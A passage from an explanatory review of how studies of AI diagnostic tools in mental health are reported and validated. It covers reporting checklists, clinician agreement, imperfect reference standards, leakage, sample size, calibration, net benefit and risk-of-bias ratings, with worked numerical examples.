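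Some of the most useful reporting items for mental health are in STARD 2015. Authors should define the cut-offs for both the index test and the reference standard and say whether they were chosen in advance. They should also report how severe the condition was in participants who had it and what other diagnoses the rest had. Readers can then see whether the study included the cases that are hardest to classify.

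Authors also report whether the people carrying out the index test knew the diagnosis. This can matter for software too, because some programs depend on human observers. *AI-enabled clinical decision support tools for mental healthcare* (Kleine, Kokje and colleagues, 2025) describes an autism aid for which trained analysts watch videos that caregivers upload and answer questions about the child's behaviour. The algorithm uses their answers. An analyst who already knew that a child had autism might see more signs of it.

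STARD-AI is weaker than TRIPOD+AI on fairness. It calls for details of error analyses and of bias and fairness assessments "if undertaken", so a team that never compared the tool's performance in men and women has nothing to report. TRIPOD+AI calls for performance estimates for key subgroups. STARD-AI does have an item for commercial interests separate from the one for funding, which would cover a study that received no outside money but whose authors own shares in the product. Two other new items cover access to data and code, and whether anyone can audit the software's stored outputs.

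A filled-in copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, from a preprint about a test based on acoustic features, shows which items authors may struggle to report. It lists a manuscript location for 39 of the 48 entries. The nine left blank include sample size, fairness, registration, the protocol, commercial interests, and data and code. Some of this information may appear in the journal's submission forms, but readers would have to look for it outside the manuscript.

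### The flow diagram and the two-by-two table

A participant flow diagram is a standard item in STARD, but Collins and colleagues say only that one "may be helpful" in a TRIPOD+AI paper. The diagram shows how many people were eligible, how many took the index test, how many had the reference standard, and where the others dropped out.

The flow diagram can expose an inflated sensitivity estimate by showing how many people never had a diagnostic interview. Suppose 1,000 callers use the speech model and it flags 200 of them. Interviewers see all 200 and find that 80 have depression. Because interviews are expensive, they see only 100 of the 800 people whom the model cleared, leaving 700 without an interview, and find four with depression. Among the 300 people interviewed, the model flagged 80 of the 84 with depression, a sensitivity of 95%. But if those 100 were typical, the model missed about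 32 cases among the 800, and its true sensitivity is 80 out of 112, or 71%.

The two-by-two table shows how many people with the condition the tool flagged and how many it missed, and how many people without the condition it flagged and how many it cleared. With these counts, readers can recalculate sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, and reviewers can combine the study with others. Readers can also check the total, because if the four counts add up to fewer people than took the test, some people are missing from the table.

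### When the software gives no result

The missing people are often those for whom the software gave no answer. In this hypothetical study, 100 people have the condition and 100 do not.

| Software's answer | Has the condition | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 54 | 8 |
| Negative | 6 | 72 |
| No result | 40 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Excluding the 60 people with no result gives a sensitivity of 54 out of 60 and a specificity of 72 out of 80, both 90%. But the software gave a correct answer for only 126 of the 200 people, or 63%. Other ways of handling the same data give very different figures.

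| How the authors treat "no result" | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude it | 90% | 90% |
| Count it as positive | 94% | 72% |
| Count it as negative | 54% | 92% |
| Count it as a wrong answer | 54% | 72% |

The right choice depends on what a clinic would do about people who get no result. If it would interview all of them, the second row applies, and 122 of the 200 people would need an interview. If it would take no further action, the third row applies, and nearly half the cases would go undetected.

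A maker that excludes people with indeterminate results could also raise the apparent accuracy without improving the algorithm, by widening the range of scores for which the software gives no result. Both versions of STARD have an item on how authors handled indeterminate results, but authors can satisfy it by writing only that they excluded them, so readers also need to know how many there were. In the main study of one autism aid that the FDA authorised, most of the children got no result.

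### First use in a clinic

In many accuracy studies, software analyses stored data and nobody acts on the results. DECIDE-AI covers the next stage, when a few clinicians use a tool in live care and its output can affect how patients are treated. It has 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones, and it applies to any study design. Studies at this stage are usually too small to show whether patients benefit, so a comparison group is optional.

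DECIDE-AI treats clinicians who use the software as study participants, just as patients are. Investigators report how they recruited and trained these users, how often users agreed with the software, and why they departed from its advice. If nurses ignore half the speech model's alerts because the callers have recently been bereaved, its sensitivity on stored recordings is a poor predictor of how many people will be offered an interview.

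The person using the software can also affect its answers. Kleine and colleagues describe a study in which two psychotherapists, two psychology students and two laypeople entered 20 written cases into the symptom checker Ada. Its diagnoses were more accurate when the psychotherapists used it. The evidence is weak because the study had only six users and no real patients. But the result is plausible, since the user has to decide whether a case description amounts to "loss of interest" before the software can use it.

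A DECIDE-AI report lists significant errors and malfunctions, their apparent causes, whether they could be corrected, and any harm, direct or indirect. For example, where an accuracy study would count a missed case as one false negative, a DECIDE-AI report could explain that the recording stopped whenever a caller switched to speakerphone, and that a nurse took the blank screen to mean "no depression".

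Another item covers the learning curve, which is how users' performance changes with practice. Nurses may use the speech model badly for their first 20 calls and well after that. Researchers who know this can train the nurses before a larger trial so that early mistakes don't obscure any benefit. If the team changes the software during the study, it reports when, why and with what effect.

DECIDE-AI has no item on whether users trust the software or can interpret its output, because the experts knew of no accepted way to measure either. Authors who did not assess the learning curve can comply by saying so and explaining why.

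This guideline is meant for studies like a Norwegian project in the ISRCTN trial registry that evaluates IDDEAS, software that supports diagnosis and treatment planning in child and adolescent mental health. Psychologists and psychiatrists from six clinics assess its usability, acceptability, validity and utility, both in a non-live setting and during real care.

### Trials and their protocols

A tool can be accurate and easy to use without helping patients, for instance if the people it identifies then wait a year for treatment. The review *Artificial intelligence as decision support for adolescent depression and anxiety* requires, at a minimum, that a tool change decisions in a way that improves safety, access, functioning or symptoms. The most direct test is to randomise patients, clinicians or clinics to use the software or not.

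SPIRIT-AI applies to a clinical trial's protocol and CONSORT-AI to the report of its results. CONSORT-AI, set out in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (2020), adds 14 items to the general CONSORT 2010 checklist. They include the algorithm's version, the skills its users need, the handling of poor-quality inputs, and any analysis of performance errors.

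Several mental health trials have followed CONSORT-AI, but they studied treatment rather than diagnosis. *Effects of an Artificial Intelligence Platform for Behavioral Interventions* compared therapists with and without an AI platform at a clinic in Missouri. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* compared AI therapy, human therapy and no treatment in young adults.

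The system closest to a diagnostic tool helps clinicians choose an antidepressant. Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*, randomised 47 clinicians in Canada and the United States. One group used the system, which combines an algorithm based on treatment guidelines with an AI model that estimates each patient's chance of remission on different drugs. The other group received the same patient questionnaires and training in the guidelines. By the end of the study, 12 of 42 patients (29%) whose clinicians used the system were in remission, compared with none of 19 in the other group. The interviewers who rated the patients did not know which group each patient was in.

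This result is promising but fragile. The P value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the system had no effect, was 0.01. Benrimoh and colleagues would have expected about 10% of the controls, or two people, to remit. If two had remitted, the same test would have given a P value of about 0.19. The test also treats patients as independent, although the researchers randomised clinicians. The trial ended early for lack of money, and many of its authors, including the first, were employees or shareholders of the company that makes the system.

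Because the trial followed CONSORT-AI, readers can see from its flow diagram that the analysis leaves out 11 of the 53 patients who entered the software group and two of the 21 who entered the control group. An accuracy figure would not show this. If none of the 11 patients missing from the software group went into remission, the remission rate with the software was 23%.

At the first visit, 67% of clinicians opened the AI's predictions. At the second, 7% did, and almost nobody did after that, partly because the model was designed only for the initial choice of drug. Between 47% and 80% opened the guideline-based algorithm, which involves no machine learning, at each visit. Any benefit may therefore have come largely from that algorithm. There were three serious adverse events in the software group and none in the control group, and the site investigators judged all three unrelated to the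 system.

### Choosing a guideline when a paper does two things

Scoring a study against a checklist meant for another design can make its reporting look worse than it is. Kleine and colleagues used CONSORT-AI to assess five papers about two marketed tools, the autism aid and Ada, and found that they met 52% of the items on average. None of the five was a randomised trial, so they could not meet the six items about randomisation. Without those items, the average rises to about 59%. The papers also had gaps that would matter in any study, since none reported harms and only one specified the version of the algorithm.

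Choosing between TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI is harder because a diagnostic prediction model is also an index test. In their 2021 protocol, Sounderajah and colleagues suggest choosing by the study's main purpose. TRIPOD+AI may suit a study better if that purpose is to develop, validate or update a model that gives each person a probability. STARD-AI is for studies that mainly measure how well a test's results agree with a reference standard.

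Many mental health papers both develop a model and evaluate its diagnostic accuracy. The speech team, for example, might build its model, choose a threshold and report sensitivity and specificity in the same article. Such a team should use TRIPOD+AI as its main checklist, including the items for both development and evaluation, and then add what STARD-AI covers more fully: the flow diagram, the two-by-two table, indeterminate results, the time between the test and the interview, and participants' severity of illness and alternative diagnoses. STARD-AI alone would be worse because it has no specific items on calibration or patient involvement. *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer*, a consensus framework for cancer screening, similarly pairs TRIPOD+AI with STARD 2015.

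If the team later reports a test of the finished software in a separate paper, STARD-AI is the natural guideline to follow. The paper should still report calibration if nurses will see a percentage.

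## What counts as adequate validation when the diagnosis itself is uncertain?

Adequate validation in mental health starts with evidence that the reference standard is reliable, because a team can report every item on the STARD-AI checklist and still have tested its tool against diagnoses that another clinician would dispute. It also requires enough participants similar to the people the tool is meant for, data not used to build the model, and an estimate of whether acting on the results would do more good than harm.

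### How often clinicians agree

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) measured how often two clinicians reached the same diagnosis. At 11 academic centres, two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, without knowing any earlier diagnosis. They used their usual interview methods and then completed a computerised checklist of the DSM-5 criteria. The trials included patients with several disorders or unclear symptoms, whom earlier field trials had often excluded.

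The field trials reported agreement as kappa, which corrects for chance. Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two clinicians each diagnose major depression in 30% of patients. By chance, they would agree on 58% of patients (both diagnose it in 9% and neither does in 49%). If they actually agree on 70%, kappa is 0.12 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.29. The field trials found a kappa of 0.28 for major depression.

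To make the kappas easier to interpret, the last column of the table converts each into the rate at which a second clinician would confirm the first clinician's diagnosis. The conversion assumes that each clinician gives the diagnosis to 30% of patients.

| Diagnosis | Pooled kappa | Range across sites | Second clinician confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (mainly dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75–0.80 | 85% |
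| Autism spectrum disorder (children) | 0.69 | 0.66–0.72 | 78% |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.63–0.69 | 77% |
| ADHD (children) | 0.61 | 0.45–0.71 | 73% |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27–0.73 | 69% |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39–0.50 | 62% |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | one site | 58% |
| Major depressive disorder (adults) | 0.28 | 0.13–0.42 | 50% |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one site | 44% |

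Regier and colleagues call a kappa of 0.40 to 0.59 "good", although researchers in the 1970s considered only values above 0.7 satisfactory. They attribute the low kappas for depression and anxiety partly to overlapping disorders. One clinician may diagnose PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder in a patient whose symptoms another attributes to PTSD alone. Regier and colleagues also acknowledge that a single assessment may not be enough for some diagnoses.

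Structured interviews should reduce disagreement but don't remove it. *Psychometric evaluation of a DSM-5-based semi-structured parent interview for externalizing disorders* reports kappa values between 0.44 and 0.52 for types of ADHD and for oppositional defiant disorder in preschool children.

Clinicians also disagree when they have identical information. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to diagnose written cases. Two doctors who read the same case agreed about 55% of the time, and experience made no significant difference. This average depends heavily on the mix of cases. Four of the nine were on the schizophrenia spectrum, where agreement was worst, while 88% of doctors chose the expected diagnosis for the depression case.

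The disagreements followed patterns. In one case written to meet the criteria for schizophrenia, 41% of doctors diagnosed obsessive–compulsive disorder and 37% schizophrenia. Boberg and colleagues suggest that doctors gave too much weight to the conspicuous obsessive symptoms and too little to the psychotic ones. A model trained on those doctors' diagnoses would probably reproduce this error.

### Questionnaire scores as a substitute for diagnosis

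Many teams avoid the cost of interviews by using a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more as the label for depression. A model trained on these labels learns to match them, including the wrong ones. If people with chronic pain score highly because of poor sleep and fatigue rather than depression, flagging them as depressed raises the model's measured accuracy. More training data labeled the same way would not fix this, because the model would still be learning to predict the questionnaire result.

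A questionnaire and an interview can classify different people as depressed even when they produce similar totals. *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)* compared a PHQ-9 algorithm with a structured interview in 4,483 German adults. The questionnaire classed 2.7% as depressed and the interview 3.9%, but only 38% of those classed as depressed by the interview also met the questionnaire's definition. The kappa for agreement between the two methods was 0.43.

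*The validity of the Patient Health Questionnaire for screening depression* found that, in South African primary care, a score of 10 or more identified 42% of the patients whom interviewers diagnosed with depression. A team that used this cut-off as its reference standard there would classify more than half of those patients as not depressed.

Interviews are not interchangeable either. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product*, a study of sleep clinics, summarises pooled evidence that the PHQ-9 at its usual cut-off has a sensitivity of 88% against semi-structured interviews, close to the estimate by Negeri and colleagues, but only 67% to 75% against fully structured ones. The questionnaire and cut-off are the same, so a reader can't compare two tools' sensitivities without checking which interview each study used.

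### The arithmetic of an imperfect reference standard

Suppose a tool screens 1,000 people for depression, 200 of whom truly have it. The tool has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The reference standard, an interview, has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and its errors are independent of the tool's.

| True state and interview result | People | Tool flags | Tool clears |
|---|---|---|---|
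| Depressed, interview positive | 160 | 144 | 16 |
| Not depressed, interview positive | 80 | 8 | 72 |
| Depressed, interview negative | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Not depressed, interview negative | 720 | 72 | 648 |

The researchers see only the interview results. The tool flags 152 of the 240 people with a positive interview, so the researchers report a sensitivity of 63%. It clears 652 of the 760 with a negative interview, for a reported specificity of 86%. The tool looks far worse than it is, mainly because a third of the people the interviewers diagnosed do not have depression.

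Even a perfect tool would have a reported sensitivity of 67% in this study (160 of 240). The distortion grows as the condition becomes rarer, because false diagnoses make up a larger share of the positive interviews. At a prevalence of 5%, the tool with 90% sensitivity would appear to have a sensitivity of 34%.

The general formula for reported sensitivity, where p is the true prevalence, is:

[p × tool sensitivity × interview sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − tool specificity) × (1 − interview specificity)] ÷ [p × interview sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − interview specificity)]

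This formula assumes that the errors are independent, which is often doubtful in psychiatry. A person exhausted by a physical illness may speak slowly and also report fatigue and poor sleep to the interviewer, so the software and the interviewer both wrongly conclude that the person is depressed. Someone who hides distress may lead both to miss real depression.

Correlated errors make a tool look better than independent errors would, and can make it look better than it is. In the same sample of 1,000 people, the tool might still be 90% accurate for both depressed and healthy people, but err only on people whom the interviewers also got wrong. It would wrongly flag the same 80 healthy people as the interviewers did, and the 20 depressed people it missed would be among the 40 that the interviewers missed. The study would then report a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 97%.

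The same tool could therefore appear to have a sensitivity of 63% or 100%. Readers need to know whether the tool and the reference standard used the same information to judge whether a published figure is likely to be too high or too low. This overlap is an obvious concern when a text model is tested on transcripts of the diagnostic interview itself.

### Improving the reference standard

One remedy is an expert panel, in which several clinicians review everything known about a patient and agree on a diagnosis. Boberg and colleagues set the expected diagnoses for their new cases this way and had other senior psychiatrists review those diagnoses, but they describe the results as points of comparison, not definitive truth. Panel members, like interviewers, must not see the tool's output.

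Another remedy is to repeat the interview. Suppose three interviewers, each with the 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity above, see every participant independently, and the majority decides. The combined diagnosis has a sensitivity of about 90% and a specificity of 97%, and the tool's reported sensitivity rises from 63% to 81%. This gain requires three times as many interviews, and it shrinks if the interviewers share a misconception, as the doctors who saw obsessive–compulsive disorder in a schizophrenia case apparently did.

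Latent class models are a statistical alternative that treats the true diagnosis as unobserved and estimates it from the pattern of results across several imperfect tests. Two tests are not enough, because there are five unknowns (the prevalence and each test's sensitivity and specificity). Two tests sort people into four groups, which supply only three independent pieces of information once the total is known. Three tests supply seven pieces of information, which matches the number of unknowns.

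The simplest latent class models assume that the tests' errors are independent. If a questionnaire, an interview and a speech model all give positive results for people who are physically exhausted but not depressed, the latent class model will count that agreement as evidence of depression. With three tests, no information is left over to check the assumption. Researchers can allow for correlated errors by adding more tests or outside information, but the results may then depend on which correlations they allow.

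More cheaply, researchers can have a second clinician interview some of the participants and publish the agreement between the two clinicians beside the tool's results. An excellent tool could agree with the first clinician somewhat more often than the second clinician does. Much higher agreement would suggest that the tool and the first clinician share errors or that the study's design is flawed.

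### Severe cases and healthy volunteers

Validation studies are commonly flawed because they compare people who are clearly ill with people who are clearly well, which causes a distortion called a spectrum effect. Suppose a speech model flags 95% of people with severe depression but only 65% of those with mild depression. It correctly identifies as not depressed 95% of healthy volunteers, but only 70% of people who are anxious, bereaved or physically ill. A study of severe cases and healthy volunteers would report 95% for both sensitivity and specificity. In a clinic where two-thirds of the depressed patients have mild depression and half of those without depression are anxious, bereaved or physically ill, sensitivity would be 75% and specificity about 83%.

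Clear-cut cases are also unusual in practice. At the Houston site of the DSM-5 field trials, a minority of patients had only one of four common diagnoses (depression, PTSD, alcohol use disorder and generalised anxiety disorder). A study that excluded people with a second disorder would leave out most of the patients there.

The remedy is to recruit everyone who arrives in the setting where the tool would be used, before anyone knows the diagnosis. When researchers must use existing data, they can at least report results separately for mild cases and for people with other disorders. For instance, *Interpretable machine learning for depression symptom classification in NHANES* evaluates a model both in a curated "high-confidence" sample and in a full US survey population, though its labels come from the PHQ-9, a self-report questionnaire.

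### Leakage and confounding

Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model during training, for example when clips from one person's recording are in both the training and test sets. A model that only recognised voices could then score nearly 100% on the test but do no better than chance with new speakers.

A subtler form of leakage occurs when a team chooses its predictors before splitting the data. Of 5,000 acoustic measurements that have nothing to do with depression, about 250 will differ between patients and controls at the usual 5% significance level. If the team picks the best of these using everyone's data, cross-validation will make them look predictive. To avoid this, the team has to repeat the selection within each training portion.

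Confounding by site or device can occur without leakage. Suppose a hospital uses a headset to record 90% of the patients, while a university uses a laptop to record 90% of the controls. Software that classifies people by microphone alone will have a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Splitting the data by person won't expose the problem, because the same pattern appears in the training and test sets.

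Researchers can record patients and controls in the same places with the same equipment, to keep the software from separating the groups by room or microphone. They can also test whether it still separates the groups within a single site, or whether it can "diagnose" depression from the silent parts of a recording. If the silent parts are enough, the reported accuracy probably depends partly on the room or the microphone. Testing the software at a new site with different equipment is more convincing.

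### Sample size

A small sample gives imprecise results and makes the model more likely to overfit, that is, to fit chance features of the people it was built on. Researchers long relied on a rule of thumb of at least ten people with the condition for every candidate predictor. *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry* (Meehan, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) found a median of about four per predictor.

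Statisticians led by Richard Riley have replaced this rule with calculations tailored to each model. For a yes-or-no outcome, they calculate the minimum sample size needed to meet each of four criteria and take the largest. The table gives the results for a depression model with 20 candidate predictors at a prevalence of 20%.

| Aim | Minimum number of people |
|---|---|
| Estimate the overall prevalence to within 5 percentage points | 246 |
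| Keep the average error in predicted probabilities to 5 percentage points | about 720 |
| Keep the apparent fit within 0.05 of the true fit | about 590 |
| Limit overfitting to 10% | about 1,800 |

The last figure comes from the formula n = P ÷ [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R² ÷ S)]. P is the number of candidate predictors, here 20. S is 0.9, which means the predictors' effects should need to shrink by no more than 10% to suit new patients. R² (the Cox–Snell version) measures how much of the variation in outcomes the model is likely to explain. At 20% prevalence it can't exceed 0.63, and a cautious assumption is 15% of that, or 0.095. The formula then gives 20 ÷ [−0.1 × ln(1 − 0.095 ÷ 0.9)], or about 1,800 people, of whom 360 would have depression.

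The required sample size rises in proportion to the number of predictors, so a model with 40 predictors would need about 3,600 people. On the same assumptions, the median voice study in the review by Muntean-Codrea and colleagues, with 118 people, could support only one predictor. A stronger expected signal would lower the required sample size, but the formulas were designed for regression, and flexible machine-learning methods usually need more data.

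These numbers are for building a model. For testing one, Meehan and colleagues cite a minimum of 100 people with the condition, but a team should check that its sample will give estimates of sensitivity and calibration that are precise enough to be useful.

### Models that failed in new trials

The best-known demonstration of how much a model's performance can fall in new data concerns treatment, not diagnosis. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) drew on five international trials of antipsychotic drugs in patients with schizophrenia. Its models used 217 predictors, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests, to predict whether each of 1,513 patients would meet criteria for symptom remission after four weeks.

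The researchers tested the models in four increasingly demanding ways. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Test data | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same patients used to build the model | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 models |
| Held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 models |
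| Patients from a different trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 pairs |
| A fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 models |

The pattern held for other definitions of improvement and for a second type of algorithm. Conditions were favourable because the trials used the same symptom scale and collected similar data, whereas routine clinics would differ more. Chekroud and colleagues suggest that patients may have differed too much between trials, that the data may have lacked the right predictors, or that outcomes may depend heavily on context.

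Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, propose the simpler explanation that there were too many predictors for the number of patients. They mixed patients from 18 trials so that differences between trials could not explain a failure. With 33 predictors, the same type of model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.58. When they added 184 columns of random numbers, accuracy fell to 0.54, the figure Chekroud and colleagues had found.

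With more data, the smaller set of predictors did better. A combination of five algorithms reached 0.63 when trained on 4,384 patients, and 0.68 on three trials not used in training. This is good evidence that the 2024 result can be improved on. But 0.68 is still modest, and it doesn't change the finding that, for the models Chekroud and colleagues tested, performance within one trial was a poor guide to performance in the next.

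Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, had similar success with two very different populations. They built one model on 594 people with established schizophrenia and another on 323 people in a first episode of psychosis, then tested each model on the other group. Balanced accuracy for remission at three months was 64% and 66%. The models were much worse at predicting the percentage change in symptoms, with correlations of 0.2 or less in the other group.

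Diagnostic models may transfer better than models that predict response to a drug, since a person's present condition should be easier to estimate than their future response. But diagnostic models can also overfit or perform worse at sites that differ from those they were trained on, so they need testing at new sites.

### Recent tests of depression and schizophrenia tools

Some recent depression models have generalized to new data, although the outcome was often a questionnaire score. In *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025) trained a model on five measures from 366 inpatients: overall functioning, extraversion, neuroticism, physical symptoms and childhood emotional abuse. They tested it on nine other samples from hospitals, outpatient clinics and the general population. The correlation between predicted and actual severity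 ranged from 0.48 to 0.73.

That is an unusually thorough external validation, but it validates a measure of severity, not a diagnosis. All the participants had a current or past diagnosis of depression, so the study can't show whether the model separates depressed people from others. The outcome and most of the predictors were also self-reported, so someone inclined to describe themselves negatively may score highly on all of them.

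Speech models have a similar problem. Karlin and colleagues tested theirs in a large health system, which addresses the objection that such tools work only in laboratories. But they compared its output with PHQ-9 severity levels, so they measured agreement with a questionnaire.

*Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) pooled 15 models from 11 studies. Models trained on clinicians' diagnoses had an average correlation of 0.69 with the label, compared with 0.50 for those trained on self-report scales. The studies also differed in other ways, and those with clinical diagnoses may have compared more clear-cut groups, so this gap does not establish that clinicians' diagnoses make better training data. A fairer test would train the same model on both kinds of label for the same people.

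Brain imaging seems further behind. The review *Artificial intelligence approaches for schizophrenia prediction and its biomarkers* reports excellent classification results but insufficient external validation and biased selection of patients. Under those conditions, spectrum effects and differences between scanners could account for much of the accuracy.

### Calibration

A model can become miscalibrated when it is used in a population where the outcome is more or less common than in its training data. In the study by Coutts and colleagues, 31% of people with established schizophrenia were in remission at three months, compared with 68% of those in a first episode. A model trained on the first group would tend to underestimate remission in the second. The remission models' predicted probabilities differed from observed rates by 16 to 18 percentage points on average, whereas the usual target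 is 10 or less.

Researchers should check whether predictions are right on average and whether they are too extreme. An overfitted model typically gives probabilities that are too high for high-risk people and too low for low-risk people. For example, if it gives one group an 80% chance of depression and another a 5% chance, the actual rates might be 60% and 12%. The average prediction could still be correct. A team can often correct such errors by recalibrating the model with local data, but it then has to test the new version on other people.

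Calibration also depends on the reference standard. In the worked example above, 20% of people had depression but interviewers diagnosed 24%, so a model that predicted the true probabilities would appear to underestimate risk. The discrepancy can be much larger with PHQ-9 labels. In the pooled studies described earlier, about twice as many people screened positive on the PHQ-9 as received an interview diagnosis, so the predictions of a model perfectly calibrated to the PHQ-9 would, on average, be about twice the probability of an interview diagnosis.

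### Performance in different groups

Even the PHQ-9 performs differently across groups. Negeri and colleagues found that its specificity was typically 3 percentage points higher for men than for women, and 5 points higher for people aged 60 or over than for younger people. Coutts and colleagues found that their models' performance differed by sex, ethnicity and medication. They could not compare ethnic groups within the first-episode sample because about 95% of its participants were white.

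An imperfect reference standard makes such comparisons harder to interpret. Suppose the tool from the worked example is equally accurate in two groups, each with a prevalence of 20%. Interviewers wrongly diagnose 10% of healthy people in one group and 20% in the other, perhaps because they misread unfamiliar ways of expressing distress. The tool's reported sensitivity would be 63% in the first group and 50% in the second.

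The opposite and more worrying mistake is to judge a model fair when it has learned the interviewers' bias from its training data and therefore matches their diagnoses in both groups. Researchers therefore need to check how reliable the diagnosis is in each group, for instance by having clinicians who know the language and culture reinterview some participants.

### Net benefit

None of these measures shows whether a clinic should use the tool. That depends on how the harm of a missed case compares with the harm of a false alarm. Net benefit puts the two on one scale:

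Net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × [t ÷ (1 − t)]

Here n is the number of people tested, and t is the threshold probability, the lowest chance of depression at which a clinician would offer an interview. A clinician with a threshold of 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary interviews to find one case, so each false positive counts one-ninth as much as a true positive.

Suppose 1,000 people call a practice and 120 have depression. A yes-or-no speech model with 80% sensitivity and specificity correctly flags 96 of them and wrongly flags 176 others. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.096 − 0.176 ÷ 9, or 0.076, which is equivalent to finding 76 cases per 1,000 callers with no false alarms. The practice should compare this with the net benefit of interviewing everyone and of interviewing nobody.

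| Threshold | Use the model | Interview everyone | Interview nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92 | 102 | 0 |
| 10% | 76 | 22 | 0 |
| 40% | −21 | −467 | 0 |

*Net benefit, in true positives per 1,000 callers*

The model is the best option at a threshold of 10%. If interviews were so cheap and missed cases so serious that the threshold was 2%, it would be better for the practice to interview everyone. At 40%, which might suit a decision to start a treatment with serious side effects, it would be better to ignore the model. A decision curve plots these comparisons across a range of thresholds. Coutts and colleagues found that their remission models had a net benefit at thresholds between 50% and 90%, so the models would be useful only for decisions that require at least an even chance of remission.

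Errors in the reference standard also distort net benefit. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the tool produced 180 true positives and 80 false positives, but the study would count 152 and 108. At a threshold of 10%, the reported net benefit would be 140 per 1,000 instead of the true 171. If the tool's errors were correlated with those of the reference standard, the study could overstate net benefit instead, and a clinic might adopt a tool that repeats its clinicians' mistakes.

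## How well do published mental health studies meet these standards?

Most published prediction models in mental health fall well short of these standards. Meehan and colleagues judged 94.5% of the models they reviewed to be at high risk of bias, and reviews from 2025 and 2026 give little sign that the typical study has improved. However, the rating method is strict, and a single weakness can decide a model's rating.

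### How reviewers rate a study

Most of these reviews use PROBAST, the Prediction model Risk Of Bias ASsessment Tool, which dates from 2019. Reviewers answer 20 "signalling questions" about a study, grouped into four domains: participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a successor published in the *BMJ* in March 2025, keeps the four domains but adds questions about data leakage and class imbalance, and gives more attention to fairness.

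They also separate how a team built its model from how it tested it. Sixteen questions cover development, and bad answers to these count against the model's quality. Eighteen cover evaluation, and bad answers to these indicate a risk of bias, meaning the published performance may be systematically too high or too low. A badly built model can still be tested well, in which case readers can trust the published figures, though they will probably show poor performance.

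The table paraphrases one question from each domain and shows what would earn a "no" in the hypothetical speech study.

| Domain | Question | What would earn a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Participants and data sources | Does the sample represent the people the model is for? | The team compared psychiatric inpatients with healthy students |
| Predictors | Will users have every predictor when they run the model? | The model needs a prescription record that staff add after the call |
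| Outcome | Did assessors make the diagnosis without knowing the predictors? | The interviewers had listened to the recordings |
| Analysis | Did the team keep its test data out of training? | Clips from the same speaker were in both sets |

Reviewers answer each question yes, probably yes, probably no, no, or no information, and then rate each domain as low, high or unclear risk. A single "no" does not automatically make a domain high risk, because reviewers must judge whether the fault matters. Combining the domains is more mechanical. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, for example, gave a high overall rating if any one domain was high. Moons and colleagues allow an exception when a team had no external test but built its model on a large dataset and validated it internally. Reviewers may then lower the overall rating from high to low, provided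 that the other three domains are sound.

Applicability is separate from risk of bias. A study of hospital inpatients may be at low risk of bias and still have little relevance to a primary care clinic.

Describing a study's methods openly doesn't lower its risk of bias. Suppose the speech team chooses acoustic features before running cross-validation, which lets test data leak into its model. If the paper describes each step, it meets TRIPOD+AI on that point, but a PROBAST+AI reviewer will still rate the analysis at high risk. If the paper doesn't say when the features were chosen, the reviewer may have to rate it "unclear". Better reporting can therefore make a field look worse for a while, as "unclear" ratings become "high" ones.

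### The baseline in 2020

Meehan and colleagues searched the literature up to 30 September 2020 and found 228 studies describing 308 models. Only 66 models were diagnostic, while 215 predicted the onset or course of a disorder and 27 predicted response to treatment. About half used regression, a fifth used a specific machine-learning method, and most of the rest came from comparing or combining several algorithms. The review excluded models built mainly on brain imaging or genetics, so it is a baseline for psychiatric prediction in general rather than for diagnostic software.

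The reviewers rated 291 of the 308 models at high risk of bias, mostly because of the analysis.

| Good practice | How many did it |
|---|---|
| Considered the number of cases per predictor | 19 of 228 studies (8%) |
| Had at least ten cases per candidate predictor | 64 of 238 models (27%) |
| Chose candidate predictors in advance, from evidence or clinical knowledge | 19 of 220 development studies (9%) |
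| Tested calibration | 68 of 308 models (22%) |
| Validated the model internally to an adequate standard | 35 of 308 models (11%) |
| Validated the model externally | 62 of 308 models (20%) |
| Estimated net benefit with a decision curve | 2 of 308 models (under 1%) |

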